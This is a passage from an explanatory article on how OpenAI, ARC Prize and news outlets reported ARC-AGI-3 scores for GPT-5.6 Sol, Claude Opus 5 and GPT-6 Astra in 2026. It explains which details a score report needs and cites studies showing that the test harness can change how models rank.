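ARC Prize hasn't explained why there was no retest. When it changed its prompt in June, it decided against retesting six earlier models because of the cost, an estimated $40,000. Retesting Sol and Opus 5 on the semi-private games would cost about $46,000 at July's prices, and probably less if an adapter saved tokens as it did for Astra. The twelve Astra runs cost about $359,000 in total, and each exceeded the $10,000 limit in ARC Prize's policy.

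Tests by other organisations can't replace a retest, because they cover only the public games. Agno, a company that makes software for AI agents, reports 96.15% for Sol in a run labelled "cold" and 100% in two labelled "warm". Its Opus 5 run, labelled as seeded with GPT-5.6, was unfinished and had scored 59.13%. ARC Prize is working on the next version of the benchmark, ARC-AGI-4. Faisal reports that the launch is planned for the first quarter of 2027.

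## How to report the result, and how the press did

ARC Prize hasn't retested Sol and Opus 5 on equal terms, so anyone who quotes their July scores has to explain where each one comes from. That takes six details: the model, its reasoning effort, the set of games, the harness, who ran the test, and the date. These two sentences contain all six:

> OpenAI reported on 29 July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol, at max reasoning effort, scored 38.3% on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games. OpenAI ran the test itself, using its own harness with retained reasoning and compaction.

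ARC Prize reported on 24 July 2026 that Claude Opus 5, at high reasoning effort, scored 30.2% on the 55 semi-private ARC-AGI-3 games. ARC Prize ran the test itself, using its official harness.

The change in the game set is the easiest detail to miss. Readers can see from a phrase like "with two API settings" that something about the test changed, but they have no way to tell from the two percentages that the games changed too.

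A headline can't fit six details, but it can still be accurate, as in "OpenAI says two settings nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on public ARC-AGI-3 games". It leaves out Opus 5, which OpenAI didn't test.

The date matters because companies revise their numbers. According to TNW, *Fortune* compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra and found five changed figures. Sol's score on another benchmark, ExploitBench, had risen from 5.5% to 11.5%, and the higher number came from a level of reasoning effort that OpenAI doesn't offer commercially. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score also changed, from 98.6% in a draft for journalists to 99.99% in the published post. The two scores are close to ARC Prize's results at max and high effort, so OpenAI may simply have switched from one run to the other.

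A chart can also show most of these details. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues plotted verified scores as filled markers and self-reported scores as hollow ones, and distinguished the public set from the semi-private set. They labelled their own results as self-reported and unverified. They also disclosed rerunning every game that scored below 80, with a different model or at higher effort, and keeping the better result. Their 95.35% for Sol is therefore not comparable to a score from a single run. When researchers select among runs like this, the sentence reporting the score should include that selection as a seventh detail.

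### The Decoder's article and its update

The Decoder qualified its headline about Sol beating Opus 5 with the words "with its latest API and two additional settings". The article named and explained both settings, and made clear that OpenAI had not used the official test environment. It also reported ARC Prize's defence of a standardised test and the dispute over the older API.

The article left out which set of games Sol had played, its reasoning effort, and the 13.3% it had scored on the public games in the official harness. It noted that Opus 5 had quadrupled the previous record, a sound comparison because both were official scores on the semi-private games. But the same sentence also compared Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, though Sol had played different games.

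The Decoder also wrote that Sol scored 7.8% in the official harness "because" the harness discards the model's reasoning. OpenAI was more careful, writing that the discarded reasoning and rolling truncation together "helped explain" Sol's trouble.

The Decoder later put an update above the article with Chollet's statement that general-purpose API settings are acceptable. It added that Chollet was "in effect" conceding that ARC Prize's score for Sol had put OpenAI at a disadvantage. This is a reasonable reading if it means that Sol could have scored higher with settings Chollet considers legitimate. But many readers of an article about Sol beating Opus 5 will think it means a disadvantage compared with Anthropic. That reading isn't justified, because it would require Opus 5 to have had a feature that Sol lacked, and Chollet didn't say that it did.

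The Decoder could have added the game set in its update, but it left the comparison unchanged. It also quoted Chollet's condition that companies report their settings and cost clearly, but didn't mention that OpenAI had given no cost.

Other coverage left out the qualifications. *GPT-5.6 Sol breaks ARC-AGI-3 record with additional API settings* (Vincent, 2026) presented the score the next day as a new record and a win over Opus 5, though OpenAI had claimed neither. Opus 5 still held the official record, and ARC Prize's community leaderboard already listed higher scores on the public games. Vincent also credited the settings with Sol's improvement "compared to Claude Opus 5", but OpenAI's experiment compared Sol only with itself.

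### Threefold or fivefold

How much the settings helped depends on the starting score:

| Starting score | Calculation | Rise | Games compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.3% | 38.3 / 13.3 = 2.88 | 188% | Public with public |
| 7.8% | 38.3 / 7.8 = 4.91 | 391% | Public with semi-private |

Only the first row measures the effect of OpenAI's harness. The second also includes the difference between the two sets of games.

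DoNews' *OpenAI优化GPT-5.6 Sol，ARC-AGI-3得分提升188%* (2026), a short item on a Chinese technology site, mixed the two rows. It reported that the score rose 188.42% after the change, from 7.8% to 38.3%, but a 188.42% rise from 7.8% would give about 22.5%. According to a disclaimer under the item, an AI model generated the text automatically.

The mix-up may have started with a longer report by the Chinese site IT Home, which the portal ifeng published about twelve minutes earlier as 凤凰网's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026). The report first gives Sol's score before the changes as 7.8%. Much further down, it gives the correct pair of 13.3% and 38.3%, along with the same 188.42%, without explaining why Sol has two starting scores. Combining the first score with the last percentage would produce the error in DoNews. Both articles also date OpenAI's announcement to 31 July, two days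 late, which makes a common origin more likely.

The decimals in 188.42% are false precision. OpenAI rounded its scores to one decimal place, so the true rise could be anywhere from 186.5% to 189.4%.

| Report | Sol's reasoning effort | Game set | Harness | Sol's starting score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Decoder | Missing | Missing | Given | 7.8% |
| 凤凰网 | Missing | Missing | Given | 7.8%, later 13.3% |
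| DoNews | Missing | Missing | Only the settings | 7.8% |

OpenAI made this mistake easy. It opens its post with the 7.8% score but never says that this score comes from the semi-private games. A few paragraphs later, it gives the 13.3% score and names the public set as the source. A quick reader can take 7.8% as the "before" score and 38.3% as the "after". Noqta explained the harness in detail but still paired these two numbers in a heading, "The 7.8% / 38.3% problem".

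Agentpedia, a website with guides to AI agents, avoided the error by listing the semi-private score separately from the two public ones. It said OpenAI's result showed only that Sol scored higher on the public games in OpenAI's harness than in the official one. It also warned against concluding that the model itself had become three times as intelligent.

### The same mistake in September

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, its score of 99.9% circulated widely next to Sol's 7.8%. This time both scores came from the semi-private games, but the comparison was still unequal because only Astra had its reasoning retained and its old turns summarised.

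| Comparison | Calculation | Same games | Same harness | Same effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% | 99.9 / 7.8 = 12.8 | Yes | No | No |
| Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8% | 62.7 / 7.8 = 8.0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

TNW corrected its own coverage. It acknowledged that its launch story had compared 99.9% with 7.8% without mentioning the harness, and that a follow-up had described Astra as matching humans on the same basis. It gave 62.7% against 7.8% as the like-for-like comparison, which it still called an enormous jump. This is a good correction because TNW admitted its specific error and supplied the right numbers.

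But the same article repeats July's error with another model. It says NVIDIA's harness took Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level, without noting that the two results come from different game sets.

By late October, the two results were easier to find side by side. EconoTimes (2026) put both scores in its headline, then gave the harness and reasoning effort for each and credited ARC Prize with the tests.

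TNW's headline went too far in attributing OpenAI's number to "a harness, not the model". Sol scored 38.3% using a harness with the same two features, so the model must also account for a lot of Astra's 99.9%.

### Why the harness belongs in the sentence

A reader could ignore the harness when ranking models if it changed every model's score by the same amount. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, tested whether this happens, using 66 combinations of models, harnesses and benchmarks. They ran five models, including Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, in each of four harnesses on three sets of computer tasks, and added Anthropic's and OpenAI's own coding agents for comparison.

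On Terminal-Bench 4, a set of difficult command-line tasks, the ranking of these two depended on the harness:

| Harness | Tasks Opus 5 solved (of 63) | Tasks Astra solved (of 63) | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 36 | 31 | Opus 5 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 22 | 33 | Astra |
| openJiuwen | 26 | 34 | Astra |
| PI | 19 | 38 | Astra |
| Each company's own (Claude Code, Codex) | 31 | 35 | Astra |

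Opus 5's five-task lead in OpenHands could be luck, because Li and colleagues counted only one run per task. Astra's 19-task lead in PI is unlikely to be luck. The order also reversed on a second benchmark, TUA-Bench, where Opus 5 led by four points in OpenHands but trailed in the other three shared harnesses. On the third benchmark, Astra led in all four harnesses.

Records of the runs suggest this is partly because PI sets no time limit on commands by default, so a command that hangs can block the whole run. This happened in 34 runs across two of the benchmarks. Astra set its own time limits on most commands and did well in PI. A minimal harness therefore favours models that already do for themselves what the harness leaves out. ARC Prize's official harness could similarly favour models that write good notes.

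Giving each model its maker's harness doesn't settle the matter either. Claude Code was the best harness for Opus 5 on two of the three benchmarks, but Codex wasn't the best for Astra on any of them.

The experiment is limited evidence about the July dispute. Its tasks involve running commands on a computer, not exploring wordless games, and it tested Astra instead of Sol. Every harness requested "high" effort, which may not mean the same amount of thinking in each.

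*What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) found smaller effects. Averaged over models, the number of tasks solved did not differ between any two of its three harnesses. On its larger task set, switching a single model from one harness to another changed its score by at most five points in eight of twelve comparisons. But the best harness depended on the model. Among seven models, each harness came first for two, and there was a tie for the seventh. An average difference near zero can therefore hide gains for some models and losses for others, so readers cannot apply a standard correction to a score.

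Even tests without games or tools have this problem. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026) scored 12 models on 3,679 test questions under 26 configurations, which differed in details such as whether the answer letters had parentheses. Four models came first in at least one configuration. One won 16 of them and another won eight, usually by wide margins.

Researchers disagree about whether harnesses matter less as models improve. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (Wang and Huang, 2026) describes one comparison in which the most capable model gained the most from a better harness, and another in which the answer depended on the type of task. Wang and Huang's own experiment with small models couldn't settle the question. They also cite a 2026 paper by Zhang and colleagues whose title is a call to stop comparing AI agents without disclosing the harness.
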